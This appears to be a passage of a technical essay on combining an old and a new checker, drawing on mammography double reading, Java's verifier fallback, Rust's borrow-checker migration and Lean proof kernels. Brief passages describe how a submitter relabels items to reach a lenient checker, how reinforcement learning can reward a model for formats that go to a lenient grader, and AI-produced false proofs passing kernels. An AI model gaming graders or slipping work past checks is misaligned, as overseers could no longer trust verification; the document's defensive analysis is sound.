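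Both-must-accept makes more sense when the new checker is there to catch bad items that the incumbent misses, or as a temporary rule while the team measures the new checker. Even then, it rejects more good items than a single checker would. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* compares one radiologist with two on 99,013 mammograms. With two, a woman was cleared only if neither radiologist wanted further tests. The second radiologist's additional referrals led to 82 more cancer diagnoses and 530 more false alarms, or six to seven false alarms per extra cancer found. Most people would accept that tradeoff for cancer, but a team grading homework might not.

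The either-accepts rule recovers the most good work without review, but it keeps every bad item that either checker accepts. Letting the new checker decide gives nearly the same result here, with 40 fewer good items and 20 fewer bad ones. Both rules depend on the new checker being right about the 540 items that only it accepts.

Escalation is the only way to recover good work without relying on the new checker alone, and there is large-scale evidence from breast screening that it can succeed. In *Screening mammography*, two readers in Denmark each judged 54,808 mammograms, and a consensus reading gave the final result. On their own, the readers would have found 379 and 356 of the 578 cancers, with 1,560 and 1,291 false alarms. The consensus found 416 cancers with 1,288 false alarms, so it made fewer errors of both kinds than either reader. The comparison somewhat favors the consensus, because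 when it dismissed a reader's concern, the woman had no further tests, and any cancer she had would count only if it was found later.

*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 Norwegian screenings, each read independently by two radiologists. Women flagged by either reader went to a consensus decision. Of the 3,024 cancers found at screening, 697 (23%) were in women whom only one reader had flagged, so clearing every split case would have missed them. The consensus decisions also cleared some women who were later diagnosed. Of another 911 women diagnosed with cancer between screenings, 117 had been flagged and then cleared, though some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

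### When a review is worth its cost

Reviews take time and money, so a team should escalate an item only if the expected harm of deciding without a review is greater than the cost of the review. Let *q* be the probability that a new-only accept is bad, *L* the cost of a false accept, *G* the cost of a false reject and *r* the cost of a review. Accepting the item unseen costs *qL* on average, and rejecting it unseen costs (1 − *q*)*G*. A review that always finds the right answer costs *r* and nothing else. It is therefore the cheapest option when

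*r* < *qL* and *r* < (1 − *q*)*G*.

If a review costs more than that, the team should accept the item when *q* is below *G*/(*L* + *G*) and reject it otherwise. Aksu's program uses a threshold of this kind, known as Chow's rule, to decide whether to answer or abstain.

In the example, 140 of the 540 items that only the new checker accepted are bad, so *q* is about 0.26. Suppose a false accept costs 100, a false reject 5 and a review 2. Accepting an item without review then costs about 26 on average, rejecting it costs 3.70 and reviewing it costs 2, so the team should review. Over all 540 items, accepting costs 14,000, rejecting 2,000 and reviewing 1,080. Review is the best choice when *q* is between 2% and 60%. Below 2% the team should accept without review, and above 60% it should reject without review.

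The same prices give a total cost for each rule, including the mistakes that the two checkers share:

| Rule | Cost of false accepts | Cost of false rejects | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent decides | 6,000 | 2,800 | 0 | 8,800 |
| New checker decides | 18,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 19,000 |
| Both must accept | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Either accepts | 20,000 | 800 | 0 | 20,800 |
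| Escalate all splits | 4,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Escalate new-only accepts | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 6,080 |
| Escalate all splits, 10% reviewer error | 5,600 | 1,020 | 1,200 | 7,820 |

Escalating all splits costs the least if reviewers are perfect, but if they are wrong 10% of the time, it costs more than requiring both checkers to accept, which needs no reviewers. The condition above leaves out the cost of reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers are wrong with probability *e* on good and bad items alike, the expected cost of a review is *r* + *e*[*qL* + (1 − *q*)*G*]. For a new-only accept, this is 2 + 0.1 × 29.70 = 4.97, compared with 3.70 for rejecting the item without review. Reviewing a new-only accept therefore costs less than rejecting it only if reviewers are wrong less than about 5.7% of the time.

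The kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. Suppose the team tells reviewers to reject whenever they are unsure, and they accept 2% of bad items and reject 20% of good ones. The expected loss per review is then 2 + 0.52 + 0.74 = 3.26, so review is worthwhile again, even though the reviewers make more mistakes in total.

An average *q* can also hide large differences between kinds of item. Suppose 300 of the new-only accepts differ from the answer key only in their units, and 3 of these are bad. With *q* at 1%, accepting one of these items without review costs 1 on average, which is less than the 2 a review costs. The other 240 would include 137 bad items. Rejecting one of those 240 without review would cost 2.15 on average, so reviewing it is still slightly better. Treating the two groups separately reduces the total cost of new-only accepts from 1,080 to 780. But the 300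 items then pass without the incumbent's approval or a review, so the team needs good evidence for the 1%.

Stakes also vary. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a system for deciding whether AI agents have done the work they are being paid for. The system scores each transaction's risk. Transactions in the lowest risk band get a single automatic check and immediate payment, while those in the highest get several checks, a human arbiter and a delay before payment becomes final. The proposal is a company's specification and includes no experiment. The cost rule supports human review for large transactions because blocking a legitimate one is expensive too. When *L* is huge but *G* is small, as with a suspicious question about nerve agents, the rule may instead favor rejecting the item without human review, because raising *L* increases the expected loss from accepting but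 not from rejecting.

Fanshawe and colleagues also mention accepting a random share of splits to keep both error rates within set limits. Accepting a random half of the new-only accepts and rejecting all the old-only accepts would give about 3,600 good and 110 bad items. At the prices above, this costs 13,000, halfway between requiring both checkers and letting the new one decide, so it is never cheaper than the better of the two. It also means two identical items can get different verdicts.

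### When a checker gives no verdict

All these rules assume that each checker returns a yes or no, but checkers also time out, crash and abstain. A team has to decide in advance what happens to the item then. A system "fails closed" if it treats a missing verdict as a rejection and "fails open" if it treats one as an acceptance. Aksu argues for failing closed on every tool error, timeout and crash, so that the false-accept rate depends on the checker's judgement and not on the reliability of the servers.

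The both-must-accept rule guarantees that no item the incumbent would reject can pass. This still holds if the new checker times out and the team uses the incumbent's verdict alone, but not if the incumbent times out and the new checker decides alone. A missing incumbent verdict should therefore count as a rejection or send the item to review.

If the new checker is there to stop attacks, the safer default when it times out is to fail closed (reject the item) rather than fall back on the old checker. Someone who wants to get a bad item past the new checker could deliberately make that item slow to check. Timeouts are rarely random, because long or unusual items cause more of them. If they did hit a random 2% of items, failing closed would reject 68 of the 3,400 good items that would otherwise pass, and the fallback would save them at almost no risk.

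Under the either-accepts rule, counting a missing verdict as a rejection leaves the decision to the other checker, while counting it as an acceptance would let through any item that crashed either checker.

Abstentions can distort both the verdicts and the comparison between checkers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tested several rule-based graders for mathematics, one of which compares plain numbers and returns "inapplicable" for answers written as percentages, intervals or sets. If a team drops those items, the disagreement rate describes only the answers that are easiest to compare. The paper added a more flexible grader to cover the missing formats. A team that can't do this can at least log abstentions separately, as it would crashes and timeouts.

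In the student-feedback study, Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, but 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because the output didn't have the required format. Their majority rule required eight "valid" votes, so a missing vote had the same effect as an objection. The rule's largest error was 14.8 percentage points, and fell to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. The four-objection veto counts only explicit objections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it. That made it a good choice for estimating a rate when only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. As a safety gate, the same rule would fail open, because a missing verdict from a crashed judge would have the same effect as an approval.

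Escalation rules can send an item with a missing verdict to a reviewer, usually after a second attempt with more time or memory. The item also needs a status while it waits. In *RAILS*, a payment can go ahead provisionally as long as it remains reversible, but it can't become final until the checkers' disagreement is resolved. If no arbiter can resolve it, the case closes as "unverifiable". Provisional acceptance doesn't work for a proof that others will build on or an answer that a user will read, so those items have to wait. A training run usually can't wait for a person, but it can leave the item out of the update. If it leaves out every split item, though, the model gets no training signal on the answers that are hardest for the checkers to judge.

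## Accepting what either checker accepts: the Java and Rust migrations

When a new checker rejects something the old one accepted, a program that worked last week can stop working even though nobody changed it. Its users may be unable to repair it because the author has moved on or lost the source code. Some teams avoid this with the either-accepts rule, which passes anything that either checker accepts, so everything the old checker accepts still passes. Some mathematics graders combine hand-written rules and a language model in the same way.

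While replacing a checker, the developers of Java and Rust both accepted any code that either the old or the new checker accepted. Whether this rule is worthwhile depends on what code only the old checker accepts. Java's developers expected this to include valid code with faulty annotations, while in Rust many of the cases were real memory bugs.

### Java's two bytecode verifiers

A Java compiler turns source code into class files, which contain bytecode, the instructions that a program called the Java Virtual Machine carries out. There is no guarantee that a class file came from a trustworthy compiler. Oracle's *The class File Format* explains that a browser may download one that an attacker wrote. A file from a trustworthy compiler can also go out of date. For example, a compiled class called PurchaseStockOptions, which builds on another called TradingClass, goes out of date if the developers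 of TradingClass later delete a method that PurchaseStockOptions needs.

The machine therefore runs a bytecode verifier on each class before using it. The verifier checks, among other things, that every instruction receives values of the right type and that the code never reads a variable before setting it. The machine then skips these checks while the program runs, which saves time but makes a false accept dangerous. For example, code that uses a number as an object reference could read memory it shouldn't be able to access.

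The original verifier uses type inference. It follows the possible paths through a method to work out what type of value each variable holds at each point. The newer one uses type checking. It expects the compiler to record these types in the file, in stack map frames at the start of each stretch of code without branches. The verifier then only has to confirm that the instructions agree with the frames, which takes less work than inferring the types. Oracle publishes the new rules as formal clauses in the logic language Prolog, so developers can test a verifier against the rules instead of against its predecessor.

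Each class file contains a version number, which determines the verifier:

| Version of the class file | Introduced by | First verifier | If it rejects the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 49 | Java 5.0 (2004) and earlier | Type inference | The file fails |
| 50 | Java 6 (2006) | Type checking | The machine may try type inference |
| 51 and later | Java 7 (2011) and later | Type checking | The file fails |

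Java's designers allowed the fallback for version 50 because many tools edit class files after compilation. If a tool changed the instructions but not the stack map frames, the new verifier would reject the file even if the code was valid. The old verifier ignores the frames and examines the code directly, so running it shows whether the code itself is faulty. The fallback also gave developers time to stop using jsr and jsr_w, two instructions that Java was phasing out.

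A machine that uses the fallback must use it for every version 50 file that fails type checking. Verifying a file twice takes longer, and Oracle describes the delay as a signal to toolmakers that they need to correct their output.

The specification allows the fallback "only for a limited time", but the 2023 edition, for Java 20, still had this wording more than 16 years after Java 6 came out. In Java 13, developers deprecated the option to turn the fallback off. According to OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, they doubted that anyone used it. An open OpenJDK request, *AOT cache should include classes verified using "fail over" verification*, would let the Java virtual machine keep classes verified by the fallback in a cache prepared in advance. That could shorten the delay that was supposed to encourage toolmakers to stop relying on the fallback.

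### A fallback that applied too widely

The specification forbids falling back to type inference for files newer than version 50, but during the development of Java 7, the virtual machine still did so when a newer file failed type checking. A tester or developer reported this to OpenJDK. In May 2010, over a year before the release of Java 7, McGuigan (2010), in *request for review (S)*, submitted a fix that turned the fallback off for version 51 and above.

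The fault was in the code that decides when a rejection is final, so the problem could occur even if both verifiers worked correctly. That code is short, and in a later OpenJDK version it checks whether the option is on and whether the file's version is below a fixed number. The bug report contains no mention of an attack.

Developers have also made the opposite mistake, a false reject. According to another report to OpenJDK, a version 50 class with a faulty stack map should have passed through the fallback, but a mode that records information for faster startup prevented it. A third report, still open, concerns eight compatibility tests that fail in an experimental branch of Java. Its writer says the machine must not apply rules meant for version 70 preview files to older files. In each case, the machine applied the wrong rules to a file.

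### When the submitter picks the checker

Whoever writes a class file also writes its version number. If a version 51 file fails type checking, its author can change the number to 50 and get a second verdict from the old verifier. If the number is 49, the JVM doesn't run the new verifier. Lowering the number rules out some newer features, such as module declarations, which need version 53 or later, but an attacker may not need them.

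The cutoff at version 51 therefore pushes honest toolmakers to produce correct stack maps, because they want to support new features. It does little to stop an attacker whose code would pass the old verifier. As long as the machine accepts old files, Java's protection against such an attacker depends on the old verifier being sound. For the same reason, the fallback for version 50 adds little risk. The Java 7 bug mattered mainly for files that used newer features and so couldn't be labelled as an older version.

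In general, a hostile submitter who can choose an item's label can get through any item that at least one of the available checkers accepts. If submitters can label a new item as old, the team is using the either-accepts rule, even if it believes that its new checker decides all recent items. In reinforcement learning, if the format of an answer determines which grader scores it, training will reward the model for using the format that goes to the more lenient grader.

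It is safer for the receiving side to decide what counts as old. For example, a team could store a cryptographic fingerprint of every item the old checker accepted before a certain date. Those exact items would still pass, and everything else would have to satisfy the new checker, so no one could submit new items under the old rules.

But a fingerprint shows only that the item itself hasn't changed. In the TradingClass example, the file for PurchaseStockOptions stays the same while the class it depends on changes, so the old verdict no longer holds. The fingerprint would also have to cover everything else the verdict depends on, such as the other classes or the answer key. If that isn't practical, the team can accept old labels only from sources it trusts, or run the old checker again each time.

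### What Rust's borrow checker prevents

Rust's compiler includes a borrow checker, which prevents a program from using memory in unsafe ways. Suppose a program keeps a reference to the first name in a list, then adds another name. If the list has run out of space, the program may have to copy it to a new place in memory and free the old one, which leaves the reference pointing at freed memory. Reading that memory could crash the program, return nonsense or expose other data.

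In Rust, a program that holds a reference to a value is said to borrow it. According to Rust's *RFC 2094*, the design document for the new checker, the basic idea is that a program may not change or move a value during a borrow. The old checker tied the length of a borrow to the layout of the source code, so a borrow often lasted until the end of the surrounding block. It rejected the program with the list of names even if the program never used the reference again. The new checker follows the paths the program can take and ends the borrow after the last use of the reference. Rust's developers call this non-lexical lifetimes, or NLL.

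The new checker was therefore more permissive in many ordinary cases. But Matsakis (2019) points out in *Completing the transition to the new borrow checker* that it also rejected some programs that had passed only because of bugs in the old checker. Those programs could misuse memory. The developers couldn't solve this by repairing the old checker, because its known faults were "basically impossible to fix", according to Rust's explanation of the new warnings.

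### Errors that became warnings

Rejecting all the unsafe programs at once would have broken many crates (Rust packages), so the developers kept both checkers and introduced a migration mode. The compiler ran the new checker first. If that found errors, the compiler ran the old checker too. If the old checker accepted the code, the compiler reported the errors as warnings and still built the program.

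| Old checker | New checker | Migration mode | New checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Compiles | Compiles |
| Rejects | Accepts | Compiles | Compiles |
| Accepts | Rejects | Compiles with a warning | Error |
| Rejects | Rejects | Error | Error |

The compiler warned programmers that their code might behave unpredictably and would be rejected in future. This gave them a reason to fix it, whereas Java's fallback gave toolmakers only an indirect signal. But the unsafe program still ran, so the system had made a false accept. For that reason, Rust's *Enable NLL migrate mode on the 2015 edition* (2019) left reports of unsafe code open until the new checker's rejections became errors, though it closed a long list of complaints about poor error messages and valid code that didn't compile. Programmers who wanted the stricter verdict early couldn't get it with the usual setting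 that turns warnings into errors.

A warning also works only if a person reads it. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the reward, so a warning would not affect the model unless the team lowered the reward in response.

Migration mode ran the old checker only when the new one found an error. This saved time without changing any verdict, but it hid all the programs that only the new checker accepted, including those it accepted wrongly. Skipping the new checker on items that the old one rejects has the same benefit and drawback. The Rust Blog credits migration mode with limiting the impact of bugs in the new code, but this holds only for bugs that made the new checker reject too much.

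### From the 2018 edition to removal in 2022

Each Rust crate declares an edition, the version of the language it uses. The new checker arrived in Rust 1.31 with the 2018 edition. In April 2019, the developers turned on migration mode for the older 2015 edition too, and the change reached users in Rust 1.36. The change record from that month shows that 2018 code was also in this mode, although the Rust Blog later described only 2015 code as running in it.

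The developers then made the rules stricter in stages. Rust's test file *borrowck migrate to nll* shows that they stopped turning errors into warnings for the 2018 edition while migration mode still did so for older code. As in Java, an author could keep the more lenient treatment by labelling the code as older. This was less of a security problem than in Java, where the virtual machine has to run code from strangers safely. Most Rust authors compile code they want to work, though a memory bug can still harm the people who run their programs.

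The remaining warnings became errors in Rust's nightly test builds around September 2019, and Matsakis announced that the same change would reach ordinary users on December 19 with Rust 1.40. Before making the change, the team worked out which crates would stop compiling and made sure the widely used ones had newer versions that passed. The most commonly affected versions included url 1.7.0, nalgebra 0.16.13 and rusttype 0.2.0 to 0.2.3. Projects that still relied on one of these old versions had to upgrade.

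Matsakis wrote that the developers had then removed the old checker. But the Rust Blog dates the end of migration mode to Rust 1.63 in 2022, when the new checker became the default for all code. In the years between, the developers gradually made migration mode behave more like the new checker alone, and two of them examined each remaining case in which the results got worse. It took about a year from the new checker's release to make its errors binding, and more than three and a half years to finish the replacement.

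### A program that both checkers rejected

Migration mode also had a serious bug, Rust issue 58776. The test that guards against its return, Rust's *issue-58776-borrowck-scans-children.rs*, contains a short program that stores the text "Hello world!" and runs a closure (a small function defined inside another) that returns a reference to the text. The program then replaces the text, discards the replacement and tries to print what the reference points to, which is memory the program has already freed.

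Both checkers rejected this program but found the error in different places. The output that Rust recorded for the old checker reports an error inside the closure, where the reference outlives the access that the closure has to the text. The new checker accepted the closure and reported errors in the surrounding function, where the program replaces and discards the text. The test and the repaired code imply that migration mode compared the two checkers one piece at a time:

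| Piece of the program | Old checker | New checker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding function | No error | Errors | Only a warning |
| Closure | Error | No error | Accepted |

Each piece passed one checker or the other, so the program compiled with warnings even though neither checker accepted the whole program.

An either-accepts rule shouldn't be able to do this. Write *N*₁ and *N*₂ for the new checker accepting the first and second piece, and *O*₁ and *O*₂ for the old one doing so. The rule for the whole program is

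(*N*₁ and *N*₂) or (*O*₁ and *O*₂),

but the piece-by-piece comparison used

(*N*₁ or *O*₁) and (*N*₂ or *O*₂).

The second rule accepts every program that the first accepts. It also accepts some that the first rejects, such as a program where the new checker rejects only the first piece and the old checker rejects only the second piece.

Comparing verdicts piece by piece could add many false accepts. In the 10,000-item example, both checkers reject 5,800 bad items. If they flagged entirely different pieces in 5% of these, this comparison would pass 290 bad items in addition to the 200 that the either-accepts rule already passes. The same could happen if a team grades a proof step by step or screens a long reply in sections, and combines the verdicts on each step or section.

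Rust's test *issue 55492 borrowck migrate scans parents* covers a related problem with the opposite effect. In it, a closure changes a variable not declared as mutable. The new checker reports the error inside the closure, but the old one may report it only when it checks the surrounding function. A comparison limited to the closure would miss the old checker's rejection and produce a warning when it should produce an error.

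The repaired code in Rust's compiler handles both cases. For each piece of code, it looks up the old checker's verdict on the outermost function and all the closures nested inside it. If the old checker found no errors there, the compiler turns the new checker's errors into warnings. Otherwise, they remain errors. The compiler doesn't match individual errors, which would be difficult because the two checkers report the same fault differently.

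Even the repaired code can compile a program that both checkers reject as a whole. If the new checker rejects only one function and the old checker rejects only another, unrelated one, the first gets a warning and the second passes. This is less worrying than the original bug because the borrow checker judges each outermost function separately, so each has passed a complete check by one of the two. A closure shares variables with its surrounding function, so a verdict on one alone doesn't settle whether the other is safe. A team that combines verdicts piece by piece needs each piece to be large enough to be checked on its own.

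### The comparison code is part of the trusted system

In security, the trusted part of a system is the part that can let something bad through if it fails. In both migrations, this included the code that chose or combined the checkers' verdicts. Java's virtual machine gave newer files that failed the first check a second one they shouldn't have had, and Rust's compiler accepted a program that both checkers had correctly rejected. Testing each checker separately wouldn't have caught either fault.

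Rust's developers now need such code again, because fixing a safety bug can mean rejecting programs that used to compile, and they want to introduce such changes gradually. *Reintroduce a FCW system to borrowck*, a project goal accepted for 2026, proposes a new system for comparing two versions of the borrow checker. (FCW stands for "future compatibility warning".) The remaining parts of the old comparison system no longer work easily, partly because the borrow checker now handles nested pieces of code individually. Oli Scherer, who is responsible for the work, plans to hold back all error messages until the checker has finished and then compare the errors from different modes.

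The plan is again to run the old system only if the new one finds errors, which suits a stricter new checker but not a more permissive one. In 2022, the Rust Blog also described a more permissive future borrow checker, Polonius, which would accept some valid programs that the current one rejects, such as a function that returns the last item of a list, or adds an item first if the list is empty. To find out whether Polonius also accepts unsafe programs, the developers would have to examine code that only Polonius accepts, which this kind of comparison never identifies.

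Scherer notes that there is nothing to test the new system on well and that a dummy change may have to do. Dummy checkers are actually a good way to test comparison code, since a team can make them return any combination of verdicts without waiting for a real disagreement. The Java and Rust bugs suggest several cases to include:

- Only the old checker accepts the item, and the item's version is just past the cutoff. The system should reject it.
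- Only the old checker accepts the item, and the item still qualifies for the old rules. The system should accept it in every operating mode, with a warning if the team has chosen to give one.
- Both checkers reject the item but find the fault in different pieces. The system should reject it.
- The new checker rejects the item and the old one crashes. The system should not treat the absence of an error from the old checker as an acceptance.

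A team should rerun these tests whenever it changes how either checker divides up an item, even if the verdicts on whole items stay the same.

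## Requiring both checkers to accept: the Lean proof kernels

Java and Rust kept their old checkers so that working programs would still pass. Lean users worry instead about accepting a false proof, because once a false theorem enters a library, other proofs can build on it. For high-risk cases, Lean's developers recommend requiring two separately written checkers to accept a proof. In July 2026, a false proof passed both Lean's own checker and a week-old copy of the second checker.

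### What a proof kernel does

People usually write Lean proofs as short instructions called tactics, which Lean turns into a complete proof that can be enormous. A program called the kernel then checks the complete proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Bugs in tactics do little harm because the kernel rejects the faulty proofs they produce, but a bug in the kernel itself can make every statement provable. Logicians call this a soundness bug and usually demonstrate one by proving False, a statement from which everything else follows.

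New features bring new bugs as kernels grow. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel to make it faster, adding arithmetic on very large numbers, a built-in way to read a field out of a structure, and nested inductive types. These changes introduced some soundness bugs. An inductive type is defined by how its values are built. It is nested if the definition uses the type inside another one, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees.

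There are two traditional ways to make a proof checker trustworthy. In the LCF architecture, named after an early theorem prover, the programming language allows only the kernel to create theorems, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. The de Bruijn criterion requires a stored proof that a separate program can check. Lean stores its proofs, so other people can write kernels to check them.

In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) considered a contractor who delivers a "verified" operating system and hides the shortcuts he took, perhaps by tampering with how the system displays formulas. Paulson thought that building proof assistants to withstand such people smacked of paranoia. He added that an independent checker would not reassure a skeptic who distrusts computers, since the checker is a large program too. The threat has since become more ordinary, and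 Lean's guide to validating proofs now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

### How Comparator uses a second kernel

The guide considers the blue double check marks in Lean's editor sufficient for everyday work. They mean that the kernel accepted the proof, assuming the author and the imported libraries are honest. For competitions with large prizes, or when an AI system may be trying to cheat, it recommends the Comparator tool with an external checker turned on.

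The documentation of Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure. Someone trustworthy writes the statement of the theorem in a "challenge" file, and the other party supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the computer.
2. It exports the results to a plain data format.
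3. It confirms that the two files state the same theorem, including every definition the statement relies on.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It replays the proof in Lean's official kernel and, if the user has asked for it, in nanoda.

Nanoda is a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, whereas the official one is in C++. It is off in the documentation's sample configuration. Turning it on weakens one of Comparator's assumptions from "the Lean kernel is correct" to "the Lean kernel or nanoda is correct". Even the weaker assumption is stronger than necessary, because requiring both kernels to accept still works when both have soundness bugs, as long as no false proof gets through both.

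A second kernel can't catch a fault in something both kernels depend on. They read the same exported proof, use the same logic and rely on the same challenge file. In an example from the documentation, the challenge is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, with a blank left for the answer. The solver fills the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis", then proves that the hypothesis is true if and only if it is true. Any correct kernel would accept this proof because it is valid, but it doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves definitions open.

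Faults can also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem in Lean 4.33.1. The cause was a fault in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text, which the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 for code review. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the firm stressed that it was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

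### Testing the kernels against each other

Slides from Lean (2026) argue for using several kernels because their disagreements expose bugs that one kernel alone would miss. The Lean Kernel Arena, the public test bench mentioned earlier, looks for such disagreements and also has tests with known answers. In late November 2026, it listed 36 checkers and 277 tests: 97 invalid proofs that a checker must reject, 150 valid proofs that it must accept, and 30 corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. The suite has grown since the results quoted earlier for the reject-everything program.

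A checker can also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support a feature the proof uses. The arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined too. Declined tests don't count as errors and affect the ranking only as the last tie-breaker. This is fair to a developer still building a kernel, but a team that requires both checkers to accept has to treat a declined proof as not accepted.

| | Official kernel (C++) | nanoda (Rust) | lean4lean (Lean) |
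|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | 150 | 148 | 143 |
| Valid proofs wrongly rejected | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Valid proofs declined | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Time to check Lean's main mathematics library | 33.7 min | 16.0 min | 40.3 min |

Requiring both the official kernel and nanoda to accept would lose two of the 150 valid proofs and increase computing time by about half. For most users, these are minor drawbacks.

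The official kernel and nanoda also split on five of the 30 corner cases, with nanoda accepting three and the official kernel accepting the other two. None of the five is a known soundness problem, but they show that the two programs behave differently. Both kernels reject all 97 invalid proofs, which is reassuring about known faults but is little evidence about unknown ones. The tests are public and developers can use them to repair their kernels, so a good score partly reflects those repairs.

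### The false proof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture has remained unproved for nearly a century.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with help from an AI system. The official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who leads Lean's development, explained the failure in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

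Two unrelated bugs were involved. The official kernel left out a check when it processed certain nested inductive types, so it didn't inspect part of the proof. The old version of nanoda inspected that part but wrongly accepted something in it, because of a bug in how it verified the reading of a field from a structure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 21 | Nanoda's bug, reported by Jeremy Chen, is fixed |
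| July 22 | Lean 4.32.1 fixes a different soundness bug in the official kernel |
| July 25 | Kumar publishes the false disproof |
| July 28 | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of False and reports the kernel bug |
| July 28 | Lean's developers push a fix within an hour and release Lean 4.32.2 |

The bug fixed on July 22 was less serious. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an attacker could exploit it only with code running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator keeps untrusted code out of that process, so the bug did not affect it. The Collatz bug did work through Comparator, as Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for version 4.32.2. The notes strongly recommend that anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs also upgrade nanoda.

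The advice matters because Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda should have rejected the disproof three days before anyone reported the fault. Nanoda's developers had already closed the gap by July 25, and it never had the official kernel's bug. The second kernel was useful even though it had failed once. Lean's later release notes list several soundness bugs, some of which could also get a false proof through Comparator unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda.

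The disproof used a bug in nanoda that had become public only days earlier, so the timing looks suspicious. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find this sort of bug. If he is right, bugs in several kernels will tend to surface at about the same time, and users who are slow to update will more often have known bugs in both of their checkers.

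A shadow run on ordinary proofs would not have revealed the official kernel's bug, because the two kernels would have agreed on all of them. Lean's front end, which processes what people type, catches the faulty expression, so the bug was reachable only through code that sends a definition straight to the kernel. The bug was easier to notice because the false theorem was a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which draws experts within days, whereas an obscure false lemma in a software verification project might not.

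Paulson discussed the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He declined to gloat, because people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which he helped create. Judging by a passage that readers quoted on Hacker News, he blames designs that keep proof objects, since these seem to lead to more features in the kernel. That is a reason to prefer smaller kernels, but the stored proofs also made it possible to write nanoda.

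### Why lean4lean had the same bug

Lean4lean, the checker written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel and lacked the same check. Choosing it as the second checker because it was written in a different programming language would not have protected against this false proof, even with the newest version.

The failure fits the warning from Lean Kernel Arena mentioned earlier. By late November, lean4lean was correctly rejecting an invalid proof called "nested-unused-param", whose name suggests it tests the July bug. Other entries in the arena aren't independent checks either. Kefir and kefir-wasm, for example, have the same version identifier. It helps when developers state where their code came from. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, that kernel was written from scratch, is not a copy of nanoda, and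 derives certain facts that other checkers could read from the exported proof.

### Why independent authors make the same mistakes

Separately written checkers can accept the same bad items even if they share no code. If the checkers' mistakes were independent in the 10,000-item example, both would accept about 2 of the 6,000 bad items, but they both accept 40.

Suppose 100 of the bad items are subtle and the other 5,900 are obvious. The incumbent accepts 50 of the subtle items and 10 of the obvious ones, while the new checker accepts 80 and 100. If the checkers' mistakes are independent within each group, both would accept, on average, 50 × 80/100 = 40 of the subtle items and 10 × 100/5,900 = 0.2 of the obvious ones, or about 40 in total. The mistakes are correlated across all 6,000 items only because some items are hard for both checkers.

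Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986, when engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by running several versions and taking a vote. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million inputs. Six versions never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. Chance would produce far fewer joint failures, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The programmers were students and nobody was attacking the programs, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other checkers, but the experiment shows that having separate teams write the checkers is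 not enough to justify multiplying their error rates.

The arena's results have the same pattern. Metalean-fast, written in Lean, wrongly accepts 5 of the 97 invalid proofs, and nanoclo-fortran, written in Fortran, wrongly accepts 6. If their errors were independent, they would have about 0.3 in common on average. They have three in common, all on proofs with "nested" in their names. Six checkers, written in five programming languages, wrongly accept the same one of these proofs. The arena's tests are not a random sample of bad proofs, and some of the six checkers may have common ancestors. Still, nested inductive types were also behind the July bug, and *Lean4Lean* lists them among the features it associates with the kernel's growth. A team looking for errors that two checkers share should start with the most complicated part of the specification.

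### Language models and reward models

Language models share far more than a specification, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models used as judges favor answers from models similar to themselves.

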